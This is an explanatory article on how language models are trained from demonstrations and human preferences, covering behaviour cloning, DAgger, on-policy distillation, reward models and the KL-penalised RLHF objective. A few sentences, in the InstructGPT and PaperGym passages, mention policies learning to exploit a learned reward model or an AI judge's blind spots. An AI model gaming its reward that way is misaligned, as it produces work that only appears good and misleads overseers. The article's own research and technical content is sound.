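# Imitation Learning and Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

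## Demonstrations, preferences and how a language model is trained on both

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways for a machine-learning model to learn from people. In imitation learning, the model copies examples of what people do. In RLHF, people compare two or more outputs and judge which is best, and training pushes the model toward outputs they would favour. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use both, usually starting with imitation learning.

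To train a language model to answer "Why does bread rise?", a person can write a *demonstration*, such as four sentences on yeast and carbon dioxide. Training then raises the probability that the model produces those sentences in response to the prompt. In a *comparison*, the model writes two answers, perhaps one clear and one that drifts into the history of baking, and a person picks the clear one. Training then makes answers like the chosen one more likely. A demonstration provides much more information because every word in it is a target, while a comparison provides roughly one bit, and both answers may be mediocre. But picking is quick, and people can often pick well among answers they could not have written.

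Most of the vocabulary comes from research on robots and game-playing programs. A *policy* is the rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. Here, the policy is the language model. A *reward* is a number that scores what the policy did. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The policy acts, the action receives a reward, and training makes highly rewarded actions more likely. This works when someone can specify the reward, as with the score in an Atari game, but nobody has a formula for scoring how well a model explains bread.

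*Behaviour cloning*, the simplest kind of imitation learning, uses no reward. It treats the demonstrations as a list of situations s and the actions a that the demonstrator took in them, and looks for the policy π that maximises the average of log π(a | s). *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses the same demonstrations to infer a reward function that would explain them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) distinguish imitation, which recovers the expert's behaviour directly, from the inverse method, which recovers a reward that should produce the behaviour when maximised. RLHF also learns a reward, but from people's comparisons of answers. It fits a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a score, to these comparisons, and then trains the policy to score well.

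### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and the software draws one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The terms used for robots therefore also apply here. The *state* is the prompt plus everything written so far, the *action* is the next token, and the *transition* to a new state is the appending of that token.

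Sun and van der Schaar give a two-step example. The starting state is "The color of the sky". The model picks "is", so the state becomes "The color of the sky is". It then picks "blue", which completes the answer. For longer answers, the model continues until it picks an end-of-text marker or reaches a length limit.

The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write it:

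π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

If the model gives "is" a probability of 0.8 and then gives "blue" 0.6, the two-token answer has probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the log-probability of a written answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Behaviour cloning on text trains the model to increase this sum, which is the same as training it to predict the next token.

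Generating text differs from controlling a robot in two ways. The next state is certain, because the software simply appends the chosen token to the text, whereas a robot's wheel may slip. The environment also provides no reward, so developers have to get one from data. But language models share the robot's difficulty with its own past actions. Each token the model picks becomes part of the state for the next pick, so an early mistake can lead it into text unlike anything its demonstrators wrote, and its errors can then grow.

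It is also common to describe the same process more coarsely, with the whole response as one action. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT model, sets up reinforcement learning this way. The model responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the complete response, and the episode ends. The two descriptions are equally correct. Copying is easier to think about token by token, but the coarser description fits preference comparisons better because a judge compares whole answers.

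### Measuring how far one model is from another

Both kinds of training need a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × ln( P(i) / Q(i) ),

where the sum runs over the outcomes i. In words: draw outcomes from P, and average how much more probable P makes them than Q does, on a log scale. The result is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise.

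It is not a distance in the everyday sense, because the order of P and Q matters. Suppose people answer some question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and call that distribution P. A model Q answers "yes" 99% of the time and "no" 1% of the time. Then:

- KL(P‖Q) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ −0.34 + 1.96 ≈ 1.61
- KL(Q‖P) = 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.68 − 0.04 ≈ 0.64

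The gap widens as Q's probability of "no" shrinks to zero. KL(P‖Q) grows without limit, because half of the outcomes drawn from P are "no", which is nearly impossible under Q. KL(Q‖P) never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, because everything Q still produces is also common under P.

The order of the arguments in the KL divergence matters because the two halves of training use opposite orders. Behaviour cloning minimises KL(demonstrators‖model), which heavily penalises a model for leaving out answers that people give. The penalty in RLHF is KL(policy‖reference model), where the *reference model* is a fixed copy of the model from before preference training. This penalty is large when the policy produces text the reference model would almost never produce, but fairly small when the policy drops some of the answers the reference model gives.

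### The order of training

InstructGPT is still the clearest example of training a language model on demonstrations and then on preferences, because Ouyang and colleagues published the size of each dataset and the training method for each stage.

Training starts with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text, mostly from the internet. Sun and van der Schaar class this as behaviour cloning, where the demonstrators are the people who wrote the text. This explains much of what a pretrained model is good at and why it makes a poor assistant. A web page that contains a question may continue with an answer, more questions or an advertisement, and a model trained to imitate the web can produce any of these.

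*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) uses the same method with different demonstrators. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, whom they call labelers, to write the answers they would want the model to give. They then trained GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model at the time, to predict those answers token by token.

Next, instead of writing answers, a labeler ranked between four and nine model outputs for each prompt. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so the team could collect many comparisons quickly. To build the reward model, the team removed the SFT model's last layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities, and trained the network to output a single number instead. The network learned to predict which of two answers a labeler would prefer, with a larger gap between their scores meaning a more confident prediction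 that the labeler would choose the higher-scoring one.

Reinforcement learning began only after the reward model was trained. The SFT model generated answers to fresh prompts, and the reward model scored them. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps, then made high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty kept the policy close to the SFT model, because a policy optimised freely against a learned score tends to produce answers that score well for reasons other than quality.

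| Stage | Data for InstructGPT | What the network learns to do | Copying or optimising? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Mostly internet text | Predict the next token | Copies the writers of the text |
| SFT | About 13,000 prompts with written answers | Predict the next token of those answers | Copies the labelers' answers |
| Reward model | Rankings of outputs for about 33,000 prompts | Predict which answer a labeler prefers | Copies the labelers' judgements |
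| Reinforcement learning | About 31,000 prompts, no human labels | Write answers that score well, near the SFT model | Optimises |

Fitting a reward model, the stage people tend to misclassify, is ordinary supervised learning like SFT, except that the network learns to reproduce people's judgements instead of their writing. The policy does not change during this stage. Optimisation against the reward model happens only in the last row of the table, using answers that no person looks at. Ouyang and colleagues note that the process can be repeated by collecting new comparisons on the current best policy and fitting a new reward model, though most of their comparisons came from the SFT models.

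In practice, copying and optimising overlap. Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT model for 16 passes over the demonstrations because further passes kept improving both its reward-model score and human ratings, even though its prediction of held-out demonstrations started to get worse after one. They also chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score, so preferences influenced the imitation stage too. They found that reinforcement learning hurt performance on some standard language benchmarks, and they reduced the damage by mixing next-token prediction on pretraining text into the last stage. The version of InstructGPT they settled on was therefore trained to copy text and optimise reward at the same time.

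Another distinction, separate from those in the table, is who produced the text that the model trains on. Zhao and colleagues organise their whole survey around it. Training is *off-policy* when the text comes from elsewhere, such as a labeler, another model or a stored dataset, and *on-policy* when the current model has just written it. InstructGPT's training starts with off-policy copying and then moves to on-policy optimising, but optimising can also be off-policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for instance, fits the policy directly to a stored set of comparisons, with no separate reward model and usually no fresh samples.

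### Where the methods came from

Behaviour cloning is usually traced back to ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. In *ALVINN* (1988), Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each labelled with the correct steering direction. He mentioned learning from a human driver only as a hope for later, although the paper is often cited as an example of it. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), he did train the network to predict a human driver's steering direction from the current camera image, and about five minutes of driving was enough.

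Ng and Russell (2000) gave inverse reinforcement learning its standard formulation in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They asked which reward functions would make an observed policy optimal and found that there are generally a great many. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, since every policy is optimal for it.

Researchers had also long studied learning from comparisons before *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled it up. The method was meant for tasks that people can recognise when done well but cannot demonstrate, such as moving a simulated robot whose body is nothing like a human's. Contractors watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. A reward model learned from their choices while the agent trained against it. About an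 hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Other researchers then applied the method to summarising text and continuing it in a given style, and InstructGPT extended it to the wide range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI. Its labelers preferred the output of a small InstructGPT model to that of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

### How developers combine the stages in 2026

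Recent technical reports still describe the 2022 sequence, but with additional stages and less human involvement. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), which covers a model designed to run on a user's own device, lists SFT, then on-policy distillation, then reinforcement learning against a mixture of reward models, automatic checkers and task-success signals, with RLHF as one component. Some of the SFT data is synthetic, so the "demonstrator" is often another model. Training makes about one pass over each dataset, compared with 16 for InstructGPT, partly to keep the model's outputs varied before reinforcement learning starts.

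*On-policy distillation* is the newest of these methods to become routine. The student model writes an answer, and at every position training moves its next-token probabilities toward those of a teacher model. This is a form of imitation, since the student copies a teacher and nobody scores the result, but the student trains on its own text and so gets guidance in the states it actually reaches. To build DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialists, each by SFT and then reinforcement learning, and then used on-policy distillation to combine them into a single model.

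For mathematics, code and other tasks where a program can verify the result, checkable rewards have largely replaced reward models. *PaperGym* (2026), a paper on training models to write research plans, calls this the dominant approach for reasoning. With a checker, a wrong answer can't earn a high reward just by sounding good, as it can with a learned reward model, but a long answer gets only one verdict, which doesn't show which step went wrong. Distillation, by contrast, gives a signal at every token, but Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* that it ignores whether the answer is correct and ties the student to the teacher's level. They use the checker to set the sign of the signal, so that the reward is never negative for a correct answer or positive for a wrong one. This beat ordinary on-policy distillation on six reasoning benchmarks.

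Preferences are still used to train models on requests that no program can check, but the judgements increasingly come from other models rather than directly from people. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a commentator's notes on DeepSeek-V4, describes using a generative reward model, a language model that acts as a judge, for tasks that are hard to verify. *PaperGym* uses an AI judge to mark answers against criteria written for each prompt, and acknowledges that a policy can learn to exploit the judge's blind spots. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, involved collecting no new human labels for the RLHF stage. It took prompts from a public preference dataset, left the dataset's human judgements out of the training, and used an off-the-shelf reward model to score everything the policy wrote.

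## Training on demonstrations and how copying errors grow

### The cloning loss

Behaviour cloning trains a model to predict each token of a demonstrator's answer, given the prompt and the demonstrator's text so far. The loss at each position is −ln of the probability the model gave to the token the demonstrator actually wrote, so a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Training then adjusts the model to make the demonstrated token more likely, with a stronger push when its probability was low. The total loss is the sum over all positions t in all the answers:

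L(π) = − Σ ln π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Reducing this sum also reduces the KL divergence from the demonstrators to the model. Suppose the demonstrators' answers to a prompt follow a distribution p. With plenty of data, the average loss per answer approaches

−Σ p(y) ln π(y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + KL(p‖π).

The first term on the right measures how varied the demonstrators' answers are. It doesn't depend on the model, so training can only shrink the second term. If people answer some question "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, the first term is 0.61. A model that answers 50–50 has a loss of 0.69, one that answers 90–10 has a loss of 0.76, and only a model that answers 70–30 reaches 0.61. A cloning loss well above zero may therefore just mean that the demonstrators disagree.

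The training loss measures how well the model continues the demonstrator's text. After training, the model has to continue its own text, and the loss doesn't measure how well it does that.

### How small errors grow

Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake on 1% of steps while it is on the demonstrator's path, and the task takes 100 steps. If it recovers from each mistake immediately, it spends about 1 step off course on average. If it never recovers, its chance of being off course at step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, which adds up to an average of about 37 steps off course over the whole task. The two policies would score the same on held-out demonstrations.

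| Slip rate | Steps in the task | Expected steps off course, no recovery | Expected steps off course, immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 1% | 200 | 114 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |

At the lower slip rate, doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the time off course for the policy that can't recover. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that this quadratic growth is the worst case. Let T be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the policy's chance of disagreeing with the expert in the states that the expert visits. Then

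policy's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε.

Roughly, the policy has a Tε chance of making a mistake somewhere, and one mistake can lead to errors on up to T steps. The bound is loose for many tasks. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, it allows an extra cost of 100, which is the cost of getting every step wrong. But on some tasks the extra cost does grow quadratically with T, so any general bound based on ε alone must too.

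### DAgger

The obvious remedy is to train the policy in the states it gets itself into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a way to do this called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner clones the expert.
2. The learner performs the task, and the expert labels every state it reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
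3. The new labels join the old data, and the learner trains again on all of it.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the policy that does best on validation wins.

This replaces the T²ε in the bound with roughly uTε, where ε is the error rate on states from the learner's own runs and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately. DAgger teaches a policy how to recover from mistakes, so it helps only where recovery is possible. On a wide, empty road, an expert driver can correct a bad turn of the wheel within seconds, so u is small. On a cliff road, the same mistake may be impossible to correct, so u may be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again.

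Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in a 3D racing game, with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. It beat earlier methods on both. But the expert has to be available throughout training to label the states the learner reaches. A person teaching a language model this way would have to read the model's half-finished paragraphs and supply the next word at every position.

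### When plain cloning is enough

In spite of the quadratic bound, cloning remained the dominant kind of imitation learning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, gave a theoretical reason why it may do better than the bound suggests. They assume that the expert is deterministic, always taking the same action in the same state, and that the learner is able to represent the expert's policy exactly. They also assume that the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does, and trains with the log loss above. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1 (the "dense reward" setting), the learner's shortfall after n demonstrations is at most about

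8T × log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner is choosing among and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. This grows linearly with T, where the standard analysis of cloning gave T².

The improvement comes from counting spoiled runs instead of mistaken steps. If 100 runs of 100 steps each contain 100 mistakes in total, the error rate is 1% whether all the mistakes fall in a single run or one falls in each, but in the second case every run may be ruined. An analysis that starts from the error rate per step has to assume the second case. But the probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so minimising the log loss fits the distribution of whole runs. Foster and colleagues show that this limits the share of runs containing any disagreement with the expert, however long the runs are. If the expert is deterministic, the learner and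 the expert are in the same states until they first disagree, so this share is the same whether one counts the learner's runs or the expert's. Each spoiled run falls short of the expert by at most T, with no further penalty for the learner wandering into unfamiliar states.

The table above still holds for a policy that slips on 1% of steps, but the number of demonstrations needed to make slips rare enough changes. In this setting, no method can beat linear growth for every class of policies, even one that can query the expert, as DAgger does.

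DAgger keeps an advantage in other settings, such as when each step has its own policy, or when the expert's behaviour is hard to copy but its effects are easy to correct a step later. The guarantee also weakens if the learner can't represent the expert. Under one natural measure of that mismatch, the remaining error per step is again multiplied by the length of the task, and no amount of data removes it. This could easily happen when a small language model clones a much larger one.

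Experts who choose randomly are harder still to imitate. Suppose an expert takes the better of two branches 60% of the time, and every later step earns 1 on that branch and 0 on the other. The learner never sees rewards, so it can only try to match the 60%. If its estimate is one percentage point too low, it loses about 1 unit of reward over 100 steps and about 2 over 200. Keeping the loss at 1 over 200 steps requires an estimate twice as accurate, and halving a sampling error takes four times as many demonstrations. The number of demonstrations needed therefore grows with the square of the task's length, even though every assumption about the learner still holds. Querying the expert again only produces another random draw, and Foster and colleagues prove that interactive methods face the same lower bound. The number grows linearly if no single choice affects the total reward much.

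Their experiments mostly tested the favourable case. They cloned a simulated walking robot and an agent playing the Atari game BeamRider, making both experts deterministic and giving the learner the same network architecture as the expert. With rewards rescaled so that longer tasks weren't worth more, the learner's shortfall stayed roughly flat as runs went from 50 to 500 steps, and for BeamRider it shrank slightly. It rose a little with length in a simple driving game, and clearly rose in the one language task, closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this to longer bracket strings requiring a more complicated policy, and the size of the expert's weights did grow with length. That is plausible, but the shortfall still grew most with length in the test most like language modelling. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, a 2026 reply, asserts in its subtitle "the optimality of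 on-policy distillation for noisy expert feedback".

### Can a model recover from its own text?

Human writers are random experts, since the same person asked the same question twice will give different answers. A language model also can't take back a token, so a mistake stays in its context for the rest of the answer. Both facts suggest that error grows quadratically with the length of the answer. But most departures from a demonstrator's wording aren't mistakes, because a different synonym or order of points usually works just as well. A model can also write "wait, that's wrong" and redo a step.

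How much this helps depends on whether a strong writer can recover from a bad beginning, which is close to what u measures. Two papers tested this by having a teacher finish mathematical reasoning that a student had started. In *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the teacher was a stronger model, and its accuracy dropped quickly toward the student's as the student's portion got longer. In *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher was the same model as the student but had a different prompt. On answers that the student got wrong, the teacher did markedly worse the later it took over. So a model can often recover from an early slip in a derivation, but has much more trouble recovering from a long wrong argument. This matters for long reasoning, where a policy trained only on good demonstrations has the most chances to make mistakes.

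### On-policy distillation as DAgger with a teacher model

DAgger becomes practical for text if the expert is another language model. A teacher model can evaluate every token of a student's answer in a single pass, without writing anything itself. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, which names DAgger as an inspiration, each token the student writes receives the score

ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability),

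where both models see the same preceding text. A reinforcement-learning update then makes tokens with high scores more likely and tokens with low scores less likely.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −2.3. Averaged over the student's own text, the scores equal −KL(student‖teacher), so training minimises the "reverse" KL, while cloning minimises the "forward" KL from demonstrator to model. The method also differs from DAgger in that the student trains on fresh text instead of an accumulated dataset and, in this version, the teacher rates the student's token without supplying a better one.

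On-policy distillation reportedly saves a lot of compute. For its open-weight Qwen3 models, Alibaba started from a student that had cloned teacher-written answers and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In a similar experiment, Thinking Machines Lab cloned 400,000 teacher-written answers to reach 60%, then used about 150 steps of on-policy distillation to reach 70%. It estimates that continuing to clone would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute, depending on whether the teacher-written data already existed. The estimate extrapolates the cloning curve to about two million prompts, but nobody trained on that many.

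In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, overlooking that the ice would melt. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, which is more precise than marking the whole answer wrong. But they did not penalise the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from everything before it.

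### Where the teacher's signal becomes unreliable

The ice-cube answer is one example of a more general problem. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the student's behaviour is likely under the teacher model. But the teacher's probabilities depend on the text the student has already written. If that text contains an error, the most likely continuation may be one that continues the error. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes the teacher's distribution after an error as a mixture of two modes, one that continues the error and one that corrects it.

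*Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) trained a student model only on mathematics problems it was currently failing. During training, the student's KL divergence from the teacher fell, so it was matching the teacher more closely on bad text, but its accuracy on held-out problems also fell.

Because errors accumulate, later tokens are affected most. In *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation*, training on only the first 30% of each answer worked about as well as training on all of it, but when trained on only the last 30%, the student learned almost nothing. The same paper gives later tokens less weight as the student's text drifts from what the teacher would have written. Most of the benefit was faster learning. With a 4-billion-parameter student, the weighting improved the AIME 2025 score by 6.9 points after ten training steps, but by only 1.7 points at the end of training.

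Other remedies change the text that the student trains on. *Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lets the student write until the teacher gives a step too low a probability, then returns to the last point where the reasoning seemed sound and has the teacher continue from there. It splices the teacher's correction onto the student's flawed text, so the student sees an example of recovering. This improved reasoning scores by roughly 3% on average. In *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the teacher takes over when the student writes a token outside the teacher's top choices, and hands control back once the teacher writes something the student might plausibly have written. In the main test, this beat ordinary on-policy distillation by 3.28 points, and it overtook that method with only about a quarter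 of the training examples. Ross and colleagues included a similar option in the original DAgger, letting the expert control some of the early steps because an untrained policy wanders into states that a better one would never visit.

A stronger teacher doesn't necessarily produce a better student. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that the most capable teacher gave the poorest results. Distillation tended to succeed when the teacher's token scores separated the student's correct answers from its incorrect ones. A teacher that writes very differently from the student may give low scores to good and bad answers alike.

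To save computation, some developers compare the two models only on the teacher's most likely tokens and rescale those probabilities to add up to 1. The loss then ignores how much probability the student puts on all other tokens. *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (Huang and Wei, 2026) found that this could make training collapse. Adding one category for all the remaining tokens raised one student's score on the MATH500 benchmark from 68.78% to 77.88%.

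### Which of the teacher's faults the student learns

On-policy distillation can also make a student worse as training continues. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) followed students learning multi-step agent tasks. On tasks the teacher never solved, the students improved, overtook the teacher, and then declined. By the last checkpoint, their success rate on these tasks had fallen from its peak by 27.4 percentage points for a Qwen student and 22.1 for a Gemma student. Success rates on tasks the teacher always solved stayed near their peak. Stopping training early only partly fixes the problem, because success rates peaked at different times for different kinds of task.

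Whether a student learns a specific error from its teacher depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, trained teachers to end a list one item early in about 20% of their outputs, an error the students almost never made before distillation. They then distilled the teachers into the students for 42 steps, using text the students had generated. The students' error rate rose by 13 to 23 percentage points with forward KL and by less than 0.05 with reverse KL.

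A reverse-KL update is proportional to how often the student already takes the action, so a student that rarely makes an error is slow to learn it. Suppose the teacher makes an error 20% of the time and the student makes it 0.07% of the time. By the formulas in *ErrOPD*, the initial push toward the error is about 50 times stronger under forward KL than under reverse KL. Reverse KL only delays the copying, because its minimum is still where the student matches the teacher, faults included. When Li and colleagues trained for 210 steps instead of the original 42, three of eight Qwen3 runs picked up the error. Qwen3 students that started out making it in just 0.11% of samples picked it up within 42 steps, reaching at least half the teacher's rate. Evaluation that always takes the most likely token did not detect the inherited error on Qwen3, so developers need to check sampled outputs as well.

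The same property limits what a student can learn through reverse KL. If the student almost never produces a useful behaviour, training on its own samples can rarely reinforce that behaviour, even if the teacher rates it highly. Developers therefore usually start by cloning teacher-written text, since the forward KL in cloning can introduce behaviour that the student lacks, and then switch to on-policy distillation.

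### Cloning so that later training can still improve the model

Reinforcement learning has the same weakness, because it can only reinforce actions that the policy sometimes takes, and a cloned policy may never take some of the actions it needs. Suppose a demonstrator takes a useful action 10% of the time in some state, and the dataset contains five visits to that state. There is a 59% chance that the action never appears in the data. A policy that copies the observed frequencies then gives the action a probability of zero, so it never tries the action during reinforcement learning and can't learn that it works. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves that with too few demonstrations, there can be at least a 50% chance that no amount of practice will bring a cloned policy up to the demonstrator's level.

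Adding the same amount of random noise everywhere would bring the missing actions back, but it would also damage behaviour in states where the data already make the right action clear. Wagenmaker and colleagues add variety in proportion to uncertainty. If the dataset contains N visits to a state with A possible actions, and the demonstrator took action a on c of those visits, then

- ordinary cloning gives a the probability c / N
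- the posterior policy gives it (c + 1) / (N + A).

The second formula averages all the demonstrator policies consistent with the data, weighted by how well they fit, assuming all policies were equally likely at the start. Suppose there are four actions and the demonstrator chose the same one on all five visits. Cloning gives that action a probability of 1, while the posterior policy gives it 6/9 and each of the others 1/9. The probabilities of the other actions shrink toward zero as evidence accumulates, and after 500 visits with the same choice, each is only 1/504.

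The method mixes a small share of this posterior policy into the cloned one. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the mixture has the same worst-case performance guarantee as cloning, up to a constant factor, while keeping every action the demonstrator takes available to later training. Real robots rarely visit the same state twice, so in practice the researchers train several networks on resampled versions of the data and measure how much their predictions disagree. They then add noise to the demonstrated actions where disagreement is high, and clone the result as usual.

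They tested this on simulated and real robot arms. In one set of simulated tasks, a policy made 1,000 attempts, a second network learned from them which actions tended to succeed, and the robot then took the best-rated of several sampled actions. Starting from the posterior policy instead of an ordinary clone raised success from 59.4% to 74.2% at lifting an object, and from 44.8% to 52.4% on a harder task called Square. On a third task, Can, it raised success from 70.3% to 75.0%, but cloning with uniform noise, rather than noise matched to uncertainty, did slightly better, at 77.9%.

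None of these experiments involved language models, which never give a token a probability of exactly zero. But a token with a one-in-a-million probability is almost never sampled. Wagenmaker and colleagues cite several studies of language models in which a lower cloning loss did not predict better results from later training, and was sometimes associated with worse ones, because the model had become overconfident. Muse Glimmer was trained for a single pass over its fine-tuning data for a similar reason. Adding noise to a robot's joint movements has no direct equivalent for words, so how best to keep a cloned language model from becoming overconfident is still an open question.

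## Training on comparisons and its link to imitation

Once a policy trained by imitation can write passable answers, RLHF improves it by fitting a reward model to people's comparisons of answers and training the policy to score well on that reward model.

### From choices to scores

A comparison only records which answer won. To get a number for each answer, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

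P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer wins 73% of comparisons if its reward is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 95% if it is higher by 3. In general, an answer whose reward is higher by d has odds of eᵈ to 1 of winning.

The reward model learns by minimising the average of −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 points below. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this is ordinary logistic regression. Like behaviour cloning, it also minimises a forward KL divergence, in this case from the judges' choices to the model's predictions of them.

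Adding 10 points to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves all the predictions unchanged, so comparisons can only determine the rewards up to a constant for each prompt. The model also requires the judges to be consistent. If A beats B 73% of the time and C beats A 88% of the time, multiplying the odds means C must beat B 95% of the time. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that real judgements violate this. People's preferences can form cycles when different qualities decide different comparisons, and judges with different tastes may not share any single reward function. If the judges unanimously prefer C to A, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' scores grows, so no finite gap fits best.

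### The penalised objective and its solution

Once the reward model is fixed, training looks for the policy π that maximises, for each prompt,

J(π) = (average reward of π's answers) − β × KL(π‖π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model and the penalty weight β sets how much reward a departure from it has to earn. With β at zero, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this collapse would happen even with a perfect reward function and unlimited exploration, because average reward gives no credit for variety.

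With β above zero, the best policy has an exact formula. Both parts of J are averages over π's answers, so they combine into one sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y) × [ r(y) − β ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Since r(y) = β ln e^(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) × ln( π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)) )

The quantity under π(y) in the logarithm is positive for every answer the reference model can give, but it doesn't sum to 1 over all answers. Let Z be its sum, and divide by Z to get a proper distribution:

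π\*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the previous line gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π\*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. If the network can't represent π\*, maximising J means getting as close to π\* as possible in this KL divergence. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, recommends thinking of penalised reinforcement learning mainly as matching a target distribution. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the proof is mathematically the same as the one behind variational inference, a standard technique for approximating distributions that are too hard to compute directly.

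Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, with these reference probabilities and learned rewards:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × e^reward | Divided by Z = 2.413 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 1.631 | 0.6760 |
| B | 0.38 | 0 | 0.380 | 0.1575 |
| C | 0.02 | 3 | 0.402 | 0.1665 |

At β = 1, C becomes about eight times as likely as before, but A still gets most of the probability because the reference model made it 30 times as likely as C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, judges prefer C to A at odds of 7.4 to 1. Multiplying these odds by the reference model's odds of 1 to 30 gives the new odds of C against A, about 1 to 4. For other values of β, the preference odds are first raised to the power 1/β.

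| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 60.0% | 38.0% | 2.0% | 0.66 | 0 |
| 10 | 62.0% | 35.5% | 2.5% | 0.70 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 67.6% | 15.8% | 16.6% | 1.18 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 34.4% | 2.9% | 62.6% | 2.22 | 1.89 |
| 0.25 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 99.0% | 2.98 | 3.82 |

For large β, each probability is roughly π_ref(y) × (1 + (r(y) − 0.66)/β), where 0.66 is the reference model's average reward. As β grows without limit, the correction vanishes and the policy approaches the reference model. If the reference model is the SFT model, RLHF with an infinite penalty is the same as imitating the people who wrote the demonstrations. At the other end of the table, where β = 0.25, the policy gives the same answer 99 times out of 100 despite the penalty.

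For a real language model, Z is a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute. The training methods below all avoid calculating it.

### Recovering the reward from the policy

The formula for π\* also works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β ln( π\*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β ln Z.

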